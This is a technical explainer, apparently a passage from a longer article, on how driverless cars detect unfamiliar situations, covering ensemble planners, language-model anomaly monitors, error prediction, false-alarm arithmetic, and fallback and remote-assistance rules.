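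Weather, skids and frozen cameras are not unusual combinations of objects, though. A lorry carrying traffic lights moves like any other lorry, so CODiT would probably not detect anything unusual in the order of the frames. It is more likely to detect a traffic break, because the unfamiliar part is the movement, but Kaur and colleagues did not test one.

### Forecasts that turn out wrong

The car's prediction software provides another test, because the car can soon check whether other road users went where the software expected. The usual measure is the average distance between the forecast and the actual positions:

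error = (|s_1 − s*_1| + … + |s_T − s*_T|) / T

Here, s_t is the forecast position at step t and s*_t is the actual one. Engineers can collect these errors on ordinary drives and use them as the calibration scores for a p-value.

This could expose the lights on the lorry. If the software assumes that traffic lights stay where they are, a light moving at 50 km/h is 14 m away from its forecast position after one second. But the tracking software must recognise it as the same light. If it registers a new light in every frame, as the Tesla's display suggests, there is no failed forecast to measure. The test would also miss a stop sign on a billboard, because the sign stays where the software forecast it would be.

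The car detects a forecast error late, because it has to wait for the event to unfold. Many failed forecasts also have ordinary causes, such as a driver who changes their mind at a junction. Prediction software often allows for this by forecasting several possible paths. The car can then compare the actual path with the closest forecast, which prevents some false alarms but makes unusual behaviour harder to detect.

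### Planners that disagree

A car can sometimes detect an unfamiliar situation before anything goes wrong by comparing the plans that several networks prefer. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, trained an ensemble of networks to imitate an expert driver. Given a scene x and a possible path y, network k calculates q_k(y|x), which is higher the more likely the expert would be to take that path. The measure of disagreement is the variance across the networks:

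u(y) = variance of log q_1(y|x), …, log q_K(y|x)

As with an ensemble of classifiers, high disagreement suggests an unfamiliar scene. The planner then chooses the path with the best score under whichever network rates that path lowest:

chosen path = the y that maximises min_k log q_k(y|x)

The full method also rewards paths that lead towards the destination. An invented example shows the effect for a car that meets its first roundabout:

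| Path | log q_1 | log q_2 | log q_3 | Lowest | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across the island | −1 | −9 | −14 | −14 | 28.7 |
| Round the island the wrong way | −10 | −2 | −12 | −12 | 18.7 |
| Round the island the right way | −5 | −6 | −4 | −6 | 0.7 |

A car that used only network 1 would drive across the island, and one that used only network 2 would go round it the wrong way. The worst-case rule picks the correct path, although no network scores it as highly as networks 1 and 2 score their top paths. The variance of the chosen path is low, so a monitor that checked only this path would not detect that the roundabout is unfamiliar. It would have to compare the other paths too.

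Filos and colleagues created a set of tests called CARNOVEL in the driving simulator CARLA. All the planners learned from drives by the simulator's autopilot in one town. They then made 10 attempts at each of 27 routes, which had unusually angled turns, hills, roundabouts or busy streets. The table shows the share of trips completed without an accident or traffic violation.

| Planner | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts | Busy town |
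|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional imitation learning | 66% | 60% | 20% | 5% |
| Learning by cheating | 0% | 50% | 8% | 20% |
| Deep imitative model (a single network) | 74% | 70% | 20% | 47% |
| Ensemble, trusting the most optimistic network | 69% | 75% | 6% | 51% |
| Ensemble, using the average | 84% | 98% | 38% | 65% |
| Ensemble, using the worst case | 87% | 88% | 42% | 63% |

Learning by cheating and the deep imitative model had completed nearly all trips in a standard test in a second simulated town, so success there was a poor predictor of success at roundabouts. The two cautious ensembles did better than the single network in every column. The differences between the average and the worst case are mostly too small to matter, given the random variation between trips. Even the best planner failed on more than half of the roundabout trips.

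For each method, the researchers also examined 50 scenes that led to a crash. Four seconds before the crash, the ensemble's disagreement was a useful warning sign, but a low path probability from the single network was not. At 50 km/h, the taxi travels about 56 m in four seconds, more than twice its stopping distance.

When the disagreement exceeded a threshold, an extended version of the method received the right path from an expert and learned from it. Its success rate rose as the expert supplied more paths, but it could lose earlier skills, and a driverless taxi has no expert on board. The method also has to search for a path through repeated calculations while the car is moving. Choosing from 64 stored paths instead was 20 times faster, but those paths came from ordinary driving and were of little use in unfamiliar scenes.

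CARNOVEL is now several years old and tests unfamiliar road layouts and traffic more than strange combinations of objects. Its networks also shared one design, so they could make the same mistake. Bogdoll therefore compares two models that learned the same task by different methods. On real recordings, looking at where the models disagreed revealed recurring failures, most often in situations that seemed normal. But if every model has learned to stop at stop signs, they may all make the same mistake of stopping at the billboard that shows one.

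### Asking a language model about the scene

A person recognises the billboard as an advertisement because of general knowledge that has little to do with driving. Large language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, which covers billboards, building sites and fire hoses. A language model may therefore recognise events that the driving networks don't, so a car that can use one should meet fewer unknown events.

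Elhafsi and colleagues tested the idea in 2023 with a monitor that ran twice per second of simulated driving. An object detector turned the camera image into a list such as "a car on the road" and "an image of a stop sign on a billboard". The software inserted the list into a prompt for text-davinci-003, a text-only model from OpenAI. The prompt gave the model the role of a fault monitor, which had to answer four questions about each object:

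1. Is it common to see this while driving?
2. Can it influence the car's behaviour?
3. Can the car drive safely in its presence?
4. Can it cause unpredictable or unsafe manoeuvres?

The model then classified each object and the whole scene as normal or anomalous. The prompt contained three worked examples. One was a pedestrian with a bright green balloon, which counted as an anomaly because the car might mistake the balloon for a green light.

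The test scenes in CARLA included 20 with ordinary stop signs and traffic lights, 16 with stop signs on billboards or posters, 18 with a truck carrying a traffic light, and 15 with something strange in the next lane, such as an elephant or an aeroplane. The fake signs and carried lights made the simulated car stop in dangerous places, including the middle of junctions. The researchers compared the language model with two methods that monitored an object detection network. One was SCOD, which estimates how uncertain the network is, and the other was based on the Mahalanobis distance.

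| Monitor | Pictured stop signs found | Carried traffic lights found | Strange objects found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 94% | 84% | 100% | 22% |
| SCOD | 13% | 63% | 7% | 7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 31% | 47% | 67% | 21% |

Both older detectors missed most of the pictured stop signs, where the image does show a familiar object. The object detector often failed to recognise the truck, which may be enough to explain SCOD's better result on the carried lights.

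The language model's hits and false alarms are not directly comparable, because an anomaly counted as found if the monitor flagged it at any moment while it was in view, whereas false alarms were counted at every time step. A monitor that flagged 22% of time steps at random would find 86% of anomalies that stayed in view for four seconds. The Mahalanobis detector was scored the same way and had nearly as many false alarms, yet it found only 48% of the anomalies overall, so the language model's flags were not just random. But at two checks per second, its false alarm rate means a needless flag about every 2.3 seconds. At ordinary traffic lights, the rate was 46%, or nearly one per second.

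Most of these errors came from the scene descriptions. The object detector sometimes reported that a real stop sign was on a billboard when there was no billboard. With correct descriptions from the simulator, the same language model found every anomaly and its false alarm rate fell to 8%. Accurate descriptions can also mislead the model, which interpreted "a house on the sidewalk" as a house that blocked the pavement.

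### Models that look at the video themselves

A vision-language model takes images as well as text, so it doesn't need a separate detector to describe the scene first. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025) reports that prompting such a model still often leads to missed critical anomalies and false alarms. The paper instead proposes a structured analysis of each scene, which produces labels that people briefly check. A smaller model then learns from these labels to detect anomalies in one step.

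Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, describe a monitor that checks the car's response, because an unusual scene does not matter if the car responds correctly. A model first processes 2.5 seconds of video that end before the car's decisive action, and selects whether the car should continue, slow down, stop or wait. The monitor then compares this selection with what the car did. It should flag the car for braking for a stop sign on a billboard, or for driving over a fire hose in use instead of stopping.

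The researchers tested this on 235 computer-generated clips from 15 families of scenarios. Of these clips, 125 showed the correct response and 110 showed a wrong one. The researchers compared it with a simpler version in which the same model judged the whole video in one step.

| Monitor | Correct overall | Wrong responses caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps | 83.0% | 77.3% | 12.0% |
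| One step | 74.5% | 53.6% | 7.2% |

The monitor was much better at catching needless reactions than ignored hazards, a difference not visible in the overall result. In a variant of the test in which people had marked the moment of decision in each clip, it caught 65 of 70 needless reactions, such as braking for a picture, but only 19 of 40 cases in which the car ignored a real hazard. Adejumo and colleagues found that the comparison step was almost always correct once the model had chosen the right action, so the weak point is the model's judgement of unusual hazards. A monitor of this kind might reduce phantom braking, but it would miss about half the cases in which the car drives into danger.

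It also compares the scene with what the car has already done, which is too late to prevent the mistake. Checking the planned path instead would solve this, but the researchers have not tested it.

### Driving models that reason in words

Some developers use vision-language models to help drive the car. Two examples from 2024, DriveGPT4 and DriveVLM, connect a description of the scene to future actions. In principle, such a model can identify the lights on the lorry as cargo and plan to keep following the lorry. The car could then handle the event without labelling it "unknown".

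Writing out its reasoning before answering seemed to help the model in Adejumo and colleagues' single-step test, where accuracy rose from 62.1% to 74.5%. The effect of special training for driving was less clear. The researchers used 72 clips to compare general models with Cosmos3, a family of Nvidia models that includes versions tuned for driving. From the early part of the video, the smaller Cosmos3 model chose exactly the right action in 18 clips and the larger one in only 8, while a general model, Qwen3.8-27B, did so in 31. When the models judged the whole clip in one step, the smaller Cosmos3 model did better than Qwen3.8-27B, with 73.6% of cases correct compared with 59.7%. Cosmos3 had generated the videos, which may have made them easier for it to interpret. These tests measured how well the models judge a scene, so they are weak evidence of how safely such a model would drive.

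### How long an answer takes

In the variant with marked decision times, Adejumo and colleagues' monitor took a median of 46.9 seconds per clip on a powerful data-centre processor, and one clip in ten took more than 110 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels about 650 m in 46.9 seconds. The researchers gave the model plenty of computing time and do not claim that it could work in traffic.

Smaller models can be much faster. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) reduced the time for one answer to about half a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 7 m. They used a model with 7 billion parameters, a faster calculation method, and quantisation, which stores the model's numbers with fewer bits. The optimised model was about 50 times as fast as the unoptimised version on the same hardware. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with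 Large Language Models* (2024) instead pairs a slow model with a fast detector that gives the first warning.

A monitor that takes half a second can notice a fire scene 100 m ahead in time, but it is too slow for a van that cuts in. Compression can also make the detector miss most anomalies. Runwal and colleagues' model caught only 10.6% of them with a different four-bit number format, so a developer has to test the exact version that will run in the car.

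### Confident mistakes and validation

A language model can give a plausible reason for a wrong answer. In one of Elhafsi and colleagues' scenes, the description correctly mentioned an image of a stop sign on a billboard, but the model classified it as normal on the grounds that a self-driving car should be able to recognise and obey stop signs. In that scene and in one with a false alarm, changing the order of the objects in the prompt reversed the answer, although the prompt's meaning stayed the same.

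General knowledge is also of little help in finding a particular network's weaknesses. The 2023 monitor caught only 9% of the object detector's errors in ordinary scenes, with false alarms in 42% of cases. SCOD caught 80% with a similar share of false alarms. In a further experiment, a robot arm had to put blocks into bowls while a similar-looking object lay nearby. The language model flagged 83% of the attempts that failed, but also 90% of those that succeeded. Its judgments about which objects might confuse the robot were similar to people's, but the robot often failed for no clear reason. A car therefore still needs detectors that monitor its own networks.

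Developers can't list everything a vision-language model knows, so they have to estimate its reliability from tests, and the estimate depends heavily on the test they choose. Adejumo and colleagues trained their model further on some of the clips. It was then 93.6% accurate on new clips from the same families of scenarios, but only about 73% accurate on families it had not seen, which was worse than without the extra training. The lower figure is the relevant one for a monitor that is supposed to recognise new events.

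The 83.0% may be too high. The researchers chose part of the prompt from more than 30 wordings by testing them on the same 235 clips, and they say the result needs confirmation on new scenarios. Many of the clips are variations of one another, so they provide less independent evidence than 235 unrelated clips would. In the variant with marked decision times, half of the errors came from a single family of variations, which showed a mural on the road. The footage is also artificial, even where the scenario came from a real incident. A developer who wants to rely on such a monitor would have to test one fixed version on real drives, including long uneventful ones, and repeat the tests whenever the model or its prompt changes.

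## Does an unfamiliar input mean the car will fail, and how often is the alarm false?

Most of the detectors described so far estimate how unfamiliar an input is. For the people in and around the car, it matters more whether the car handles the input correctly. An input can be familiar or unfamiliar, and the car can handle or mishandle it, which gives four cases:

| | The taxi handles it | The taxi mishandles it |
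|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | A van ahead brakes, and the taxi slows down | A pedestrian steps out between parked cars, as in many training images, but the network misses her |
| **Unfamiliar** | A lorry is covered in a photograph of a forest, but the network still labels it "lorry" | The network labels the mattress as road, and the taxi drives into it |

A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would flag both the lorry and the mattress, although the flag for the lorry would be unnecessary. It would not warn the taxi about the pedestrian.

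### Predicting errors instead

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a runtime monitor should predict the network's errors. They define the scope of a network f as the set of inputs it gets right:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

Here, Ω(x) is the correct answer for input x. An ideal monitor accepts every input in D_f and rejects all others, whether or not they resemble the training data.

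Some researchers argue that nobody can say exactly where the training distribution ends. They brightened a set of test photographs in three steps, and a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. It is unclear at which step the photographs left the training distribution, but researchers who have the correct labels can count the network's errors at every step.

Guérin and colleagues also calculated what share of a network's errors a perfect out-of-distribution detector would miss, using 27 sets of unknown images and two networks. When the unknown images showed new classes, the detector still missed more than 7% of the errors in most tests, because the network also made errors on familiar images. It missed a larger share when the unknown images were altered versions of familiar ones.

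These shares depend on how many unknown images a test contains. A network might misclassify 6.3% of familiar images and, inevitably, every image of a new class. In a test with 10,000 images of each kind, a perfect OOD detector would catch 10,000 of the 10,630 errors, or 94%. With 10,000 familiar images and only 10 of new classes, it would catch 10 of 640 errors, or 1.6%. Unknown objects are rare on an ordinary drive, so the lower figure is probably more realistic.

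A monitor for errors can often use the same methods as an OOD detector. Guérin and colleagues fitted a simple monitor to the training data after removing the images that the network misclassified. Across their tests, this raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with little change in the share of flags that were right. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) also defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones.

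*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) defines an input as out of scope if it fails to activate the internal features that the network normally relies on for its answer. For example, a lane detector might confidently report a lane when none of its features for lane markings are active. That input would be out of scope even if the image looked ordinary and the reported lane happened to be in the right place.

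A network's error does not always make the car fail, either. If the network classifies a deer as a car, the taxi may still brake for it. A monitor that perfectly predicted the network's errors would therefore still raise some needless alarms.

### Whether the scores measure unfamiliarity at all

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the usual scores fail even at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Feature-based scores measure how far an input's features are from those of the training data, and logit-based scores measure how unsure the network is about which of its classes fits. But an input from a different distribution may have ordinary features and a confident label.

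In one experiment, a network was trained on aeroplanes, cats and lorries, then shown dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish cats from dogs, so the features it computed for the two overlapped, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. Detectors can also flag familiar images as unknown. When a photograph shows several objects, a network may not clearly favour one label, and scores based on logits separated such photographs from unknown ones with an AUROC of about 0.6.

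The researchers then estimated the best result that any feature-based score could achieve. They trained a simple classifier on the features of both known and unknown images, although a real detector would not have the unknown ones in advance. Even with features from the largest version of DINOv2, the classifier's AUROC stayed below 0.95 on a difficult set of unknown images.

Adding an "unknown" class did not make a network detect unfamiliar inputs reliably. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unknown. It labelled bottles and cans as unknown, but often failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are more like the known classes. The researchers consider it unrealistic to collect representative examples of the unknown for driving, because the unknown inputs are different each time.

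These experiments used everyday photographs, and the detector with Grounding DINO features did much better on several sets of road images. Li and colleagues agree that training on many classes generally helps. Their results give more reason to avoid trusting a score on untested kinds of input than to stop using such scores.

### Learning from recorded failures

*Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman) reviews monitors that look for perception errors. Some use an object detector's internal features to predict whether its accuracy has dropped. Others check whether the detector agrees with the software that tracks objects from frame to frame. Still others record how well a robot performed at each location and let it drive itself only where it has been reliable.

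In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained a monitor to predict whether the object detector YOLOv8 has missed a person in an image. The monitor converts internal features from YOLOv8 and features from the foundation model DINO into two lists of 64 numbers, one for each model, and uses the cosine similarity between the lists as a safety score. During training, it learned to give low scores to images in which YOLOv8 had missed someone.

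The researchers used 64,115 everyday photographs of people for training and tuning, and 2,693 others for testing. They set the threshold so that the monitor would reject 5% of the images in which YOLOv8 had found everyone. They also tested it on six unfamiliar kinds of image, including sketches, paintings and bad weather. The table shows the share of people YOLOv8 found in the images that each monitor accepted.

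| Monitor | Familiar photographs | Bad weather | Sketches | Average of the six unfamiliar kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 66.1% | 24.9% | 29.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 65.1% | 68.3% | 32.7% | 32.8% |
| ViM, another OOD detector | 65.5% | 67.3% | 34.1% | 32.4% |
| Error predictor using only DINO | 69.1% | 65.2% | 26.3% | 30.0% |
| Error predictor using YOLOv8 and DINO | 84.5% | 71.4% | 29.5% | 34.2% |

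On familiar photographs, the OOD detectors were hardly better than no monitor at separating images with a missed person from those without. Their AUROCs were between 0.52 and 0.55, compared with 0.93 for the full error predictor. This supports Guérin and colleagues' argument, but the comparison favours the error predictors because they learned from labelled failures, while the OOD detectors learned only from images in which YOLOv8 had found everyone.

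The advantage was much smaller on unfamiliar images. The full predictor raised the average only from 29.1% to 34.2%, and both OOD detectors did better on sketches. In their conclusion, Zimmermann and colleagues claim roughly 85% on new kinds of image as well, which contradicts their own results. The monitor also doesn't find the people YOLOv8 missed, so when it rejects an image, the car still has to respond without knowing where they are.

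### When the error predictor meets something new

An error predictor learns from recorded cases, so it may be wrong about inputs unlike them. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* tested this kind of weakness on software that finds runways in images. An input monitor checked whether an image's brightness, colour saturation and level of detail were within the usual range of the training data. A model monitor checked whether the software's logits were within the ranges seen when it was correct. The table's figures are all shares of the total number of images.

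| Test images | Software wrong | Input monitor: errors caught | Input monitor: correct results rejected | Model monitor: errors caught | Model monitor: correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20.2% | 4.1% | 15.0% | 4.0% | 6.6% |
| Medium fog | 26.1% | 19.9% | 58.7% | 5.7% | 8.6% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 6.0% | 13.4% | 6.2% | 10.8% |
| Strong noise | 81.6% | 81.6% | 18.4% | 4.7% | 8.5% |

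On unaltered images, the two monitors caught about the same number of errors, but the model monitor rejected fewer than half as many correct results. With strong noise, the model monitor missed nearly all the errors, while the input monitor caught them all by rejecting every image. Neither monitor worked well on images with medium frosted blur.

The monitors partly complement each other, so the researchers suggest checking the input first, then using the model monitor on the images that pass. On unaltered images, these two and an operational design domain (ODD) monitor together caught about half the errors. They also rejected correct results on 31% of all images, and the researchers conclude the system would be unavailable too often for safety-critical use. Both monitors were simple versions tested on runways, so the exact figures may not apply to a car.

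### Rejecting pixels to reduce risk

A monitor that rejects more of a network's answers should leave fewer errors among those it accepts. For example, if a network mislabels 20 of 100 pixels and the monitor rejects 20 pixels, including 12 of the mislabelled ones, the error rate among the accepted pixels falls from 20% to 10%. Coverage, the share of pixels that still have a usable label, falls to 80%.

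*Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* measured this trade-off for three networks that classify every pixel, all trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of mostly German street scenes. The researchers rejected pixels with a large Mahalanobis distance. They defined risk as 1 minus the intersection over union of the predicted and correct areas, and assumed a target of at most 15% risk with at least 50% coverage. The table shows two of the networks, both of which use a component called ResNet101.

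| Test images | DeepLab: risk before rejection | DeepLab: coverage at 15% risk | PSPNet: coverage at 15% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, other cities | 19% | 98.7% | 99.2% |
| KITTI-360, Karlsruhe | 25% | 93.5% | 86.2% |
| A2D2, southern Germany | 31% | 42.7% | 0.3% |
| BDD100K, United States | 43% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

On roads similar to those in the training data, the networks met the risk limit when the monitor rejected only a few pixels. On the American images, they met it only if the monitor rejected almost everything. When the monitor accepted half of the pixels, DeepLab's risk was 28.6%. PSPNet's risk rose on several datasets as the monitor became stricter, because the monitor rejected correctly classified pixels before misclassified ones.

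The datasets also differ in camera angle and labelling, so some of the measured risk may reflect this. But the researchers varied the threshold separately for each image, which a moving car could not do in the same way, so they describe the results as the method's best performance. A coverage figure also doesn't show which pixels are missing, so a car could have usable labels for 99% of an image and still have none for the mattress.

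### How many flags are right

An FPR95 of 5% would be a good result for many of the whole-image detectors described earlier. But at 10 frames per second, a camera records 36,000 frames an hour. If nearly all of them are known, the detector wrongly flags about 1,800, or one every two seconds. Even if each flag caused only a brief slowdown, the taxi could hardly drive normally.

How many flags are right depends on b, the share of frames that are unknown:

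share of flags that are right = 0.95b / (0.95b + 0.05(1 − b))

If one frame in 100,000 is unknown, then in 100,000 frames, or about 2.8 hours of driving, the detector correctly flags 0.95 frames on average and wrongly flags about 5,000. Only about one flag in 5,300 is right. For half of the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one known frame in 105,000.

The same detector is more useful where unknown inputs are common. If one frame in 100 is unknown, 16% of its flags are right. For a monitor that predicts errors, the share can be higher, because networks make errors more often than they encounter unknown objects. If a network makes an error in 5% of frames, and a monitor catches 95% of these while wrongly flagging 5% of the others, half of its flags are right. Many of the errors would be harmless, though, such as a missed pedestrian 150 m away. Dangerous errors are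 rarer, so if the monitor had to predict only those, at the same rates, fewer than half of its flags would be right.

### Waiting for several flags in a row

Requiring several consecutive flags probably prevents fewer false alarms than it would if false flags were independent. With independent flags, the probability that three given frames would all be wrongly flagged is 0.05³, or 0.0125%. The actual probability is probably higher because neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene. At 50 km/h, the taxi moves only 1.4 m between frames, so a shadow or a drop on the lens that causes one false flag will probably cause another. The runway researchers put all images of a runway into the same part of their data for a similar reason.

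The next table compares independent false flags with an invented case in which each false flag has a 90% chance of being followed by another. In both cases, the detector wrongly flags 5% of frames overall. An unbroken run of flags counts as one alarm.

| Flags required in a row | False alarms per hour, independent frames | False alarms per hour, dependent frames |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,710 | 180 |
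| 3 | 4.3 | 146 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 118 |

When frames are dependent, false flags come in runs of 10 on average, and most runs trigger an alarm even if an alarm requires five flags in a row. To cut false alarms to about one per hour, the taxi would have to wait for 50 flags in a row. That takes five seconds, during which the taxi travels about 70 m.

Missed detections also cluster. If a detector catches 95% of the frames showing 20 unfamiliar mattresses, it may flag 95% of the frames of each mattress, or every frame of 19 mattresses and none of the twentieth. The overall rate is the same in both cases, but in the second, waiting longer does not help the car detect the twentieth mattress.

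A second sensor may provide more independent evidence than another frame from the same camera. For example, a shadow can fool a camera but has little effect on lidar. According to Yatbaz and colleagues, comparing existing sensors and algorithms adds little computation, but the comparison works only if enough of them are correct. Heavy rain can disturb cameras and lidar at the same time.

### Why tests cannot cover every unknown

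All these calculations assume that the detector catches 95% of unknown frames. Developers can measure this share only on unknown inputs that somebody has collected or created. If a detector catches all of 300 independently sampled objects, developers can be 95% confident that it misses at most about 1% of objects from the same source. They can't extend that limit to everything that might appear on a road, because no one can draw a random sample from it.

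Let q be the share of unknown events that are of kinds missing from the test, and c the share the detector catches among the kinds it includes. The overall share caught then lies between

(1 − q) × c and (1 − q) × c + q

If c is 95% and q is 30%, the result can be anywhere from 66.5% to 96.5%. More tests with the same kinds of object make c more precise but do not narrow this range. Engineers can estimate q by applying the Good–Turing method to a log of unknown events, but the estimate may be too low if the log omits events that the car's detector missed.

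Li and colleagues' results suggest that engineers should not assume a detector will work well on kinds of unknown input missing from its tests. Selecting the features that best exposed one set of unknown images improved detection of that set but worsened detection of others. Li and colleagues also give a simple numerical example. Known and unknown values both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, but the known values have an average of 0 and the unknown ones an average of 2. A detector based only on the known distribution gives 2 and −2 the same score. Yet 2 is about seven times as likely under the unknown distribution as under the known one, whereas −2 is about 400 times as likely under the known one. If the unknown values had an average of −2 instead, the correct labels would be reversed. The right decision therefore depends on what the unknown inputs are like, which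 nobody can learn from known data alone.

The conformal limit on false flags that CODiT uses holds only on average. If one frame in ten is recorded in rain, a detector could wrongly flag 2% of frames in dry weather and 32% in rain and still meet a 5% limit. If the taxi moves to another city, its ordinary inputs no longer come from the same source as the calibration data, so the limit may not hold.

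A 5% limit also allows the 1,800 false flags per hour calculated above. To lower the limit to one frame in 100,000, developers would need at least 99,999 calibration examples, because the lowest possible p-value with n examples is 1/(n + 1). With one example per drive, as in CODiT, they would need almost 100,000 drives. Even the lower limit would not restrict how many unknown inputs the detector could miss.

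Conformal prediction applies the same idea to a network's answers. It gives each object a set of possible classes, such as "pedestrian or cyclist". The set contains the correct class in at least a chosen share of cases, such as 95%. This guarantee also assumes that new objects come from the same source as the calibration data. If the network has no class for mattresses, its set for a mattress can't contain the correct class.

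## What can the car fall back to, and what do the rules require?

Once the taxi has flagged the mattress, it can keep driving more cautiously, get help from a person, or stop. Which options will work depends on how much time is left, which parts of the car still function, and whether anyone is available to help.

### Who performs the fallback

SAE International, which defines the levels of driving automation, separates Level 3 from Level 4 by who performs the fallback. At Level 3, the person in the driver's seat does, and SAE calls them the fallback-ready user. They don't have to watch the road, but must respond when the car requests a takeover or when something obvious goes wrong, such as a burst tyre. At Level 4, the automated driving system (ADS) has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself, even if every passenger is asleep.

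Regulators also require Level 3 cars to stop if the driver does not respond, so both kinds of car must be able to stop on their own. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises a proposal in which SAE says the new UN rules require a car to aim to stop in a safe location, in line with traffic rules, after leaving its operational design domain (ODD), whether or not it has a fallback user.

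### Slowing down

Driving more slowly gives the car more time to classify an object and shortens its stopping distance. If the car detects obstacles at a distance d, reacts after a time t and brakes with a deceleration a, the highest speed from which it can stop in time is

v = a × (√(t² + 2d/a) − t)

With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and moderate braking of 4 m/s², the taxi can drive at 58 km/h if it detects obstacles 40 m ahead. If it detects them only 20 m ahead, it has to slow to 39 km/h. It can also keep a larger distance from other road users if the street is wide enough.

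This fallback works only if the car eventually detects the obstacle. A taxi whose network labels the mattress as road will still hit it, although the impact at 30 km/h has about a third of the energy it would have at 50 km/h. A slow car is also a hazard on a motorway, where a driver doing 100 km/h closes a 100 m gap to a car doing 40 km/h in six seconds.

### Switching off functions and taking another route

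If a sensor fails, the car can stop using the functions that depend on it, as in the designs that shrink the ODD during a drive. HORIBA MIRA (2023), a British vehicle engineering company, recommends that each driving mode have a minimum equipment list that names the subsystems that must be free of faults. The company expects one car to have several such lists, each with its own ODD and permitted behaviours, for use after a fault or in bad weather.

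The car has to diagnose the fault correctly to choose the right mode. The lists also help little with the mattress, because every subsystem is working, so no entry on any list has changed.

Rerouting requires advance warning. CEDR, the association of European road authorities, describes scenarios in which a car receives information about bad weather, roadworks, traffic jams or tunnels further along its route. The car can then assess what is ahead before reaching it and, at Level 3, give the driver more time to take over. But someone must have reported the problem, so the first car to reach the mattress gets no warning. A diversion can also lead onto streets outside the ODD, or the car may have nowhere to turn round.

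### Handing over to a driver

UN Regulation No. 157 sets out how a handover works in Level 3 cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways and similar roads. It originally limited them to 60 km/h, and an amendment that took effect in 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h. The handover has these steps:

1. The car issues a takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand.
2. If the driver doesn't respond, the car makes the warning more intense after at most 4 seconds.
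3. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, at the earliest 10 seconds after the request began. After a severe failure, it may start immediately.
4. The car slows to a standstill, aiming for a deceleration of no more than 4 m/s², with its hazard lights on.

At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 m in those 10 seconds and another 163 m while braking, or about 520 m in total. At 60 km/h, the total is about 200 m. For events known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the regulation requires the car to issue the request early enough to stop beforehand if the driver does nothing. For an unplanned event, the car issues the request when it detects the event.

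A car at 130 km/h reaches a mattress 100 m ahead in less than three seconds, so a takeover request is no solution. The regulation therefore also requires the car to perform an emergency manoeuvre if a collision is imminent. A takeover request is better suited to events such as roadworks, which the car can detect from far away.

A driver may also grab the wheel before understanding what is happening. In autumn 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed changes to the new UN rules to address this. According to summaries on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, the driver would have to be in a physical position to operate the controls and have responded appropriately to the handover. The driver could look at several areas relevant to driving, instead of only one. The car would give up control gradually and could take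 it back if the driver did not drive safely. If there was not enough time for a handover, the car would have to stop instead of attempting one.

### What a remote person may do

In a driverless taxi, any human help usually comes from an operations centre. A British paper from October 2026, also summarised on GlobalAutoRegs, distinguishes four kinds of remote support:

- Remote termination: someone disables the automated driving features until the order is lifted.
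- Remote fleet management: staff observe the vehicles but take no part in the driving.
- Remote assistance: a person provides information while the ADS continues to drive.
- Remote driving: a person steers, brakes and accelerates from a distance.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, excludes remote driving by the remote intervention operator. The operator may activate or deactivate the automated driving system (ADS), request a minimal risk manoeuvre, or change the route and stopping points. When the vehicle is stationary, the operator may also confirm a manoeuvre that the ADS has proposed. After a minimal risk manoeuvre, the operator may request that the vehicle move to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h.

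If remote operators are part of the safety concept, the regulation also requires the vehicle to have cameras that show them its interior and surroundings, and an audiovisual link through which passengers can call them. The operators must be able to open powered doors remotely. The vehicle must record every request it sends and every response it receives.

Waymo says that when one of its cars encounters something ambiguous, such as cones that may or may not close a street, it can send a question and live camera images to a remote worker. The worker answers the question or suggests a path. According to Waymo, the automated driving system (ADS) checks the response against what its sensors detect and may reject it.

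The taxi might stop in front of the mattress and send the question "Is this lane blocked?" The worker could confirm that it is and suggest a path through the next lane. The ADS would still have to find a gap in the traffic.

### Delays and staffing

In February 2026, Waymo told US senator Edward Markey that the median one-way delay of its connection was about 150 milliseconds for workers in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. At 50 km/h, the taxi travels 3.5 m in 250 milliseconds. The worker takes much longer than that to respond. If they need 10 seconds to study the images and choose an answer, the taxi travels about 140 m in that time. Remote assistance is therefore mainly useful to a car that has stopped or can wait, and the taxi has to avoid the mattress without help.

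Waymo also reported that about 70 remote assistance workers were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. Cruise, a competitor that stopped running driverless taxis in 2023, gave comparable figures that November:

| | Waymo, 2026 | Cruise, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Cars per remote worker | about 43 | 15 to 20 |
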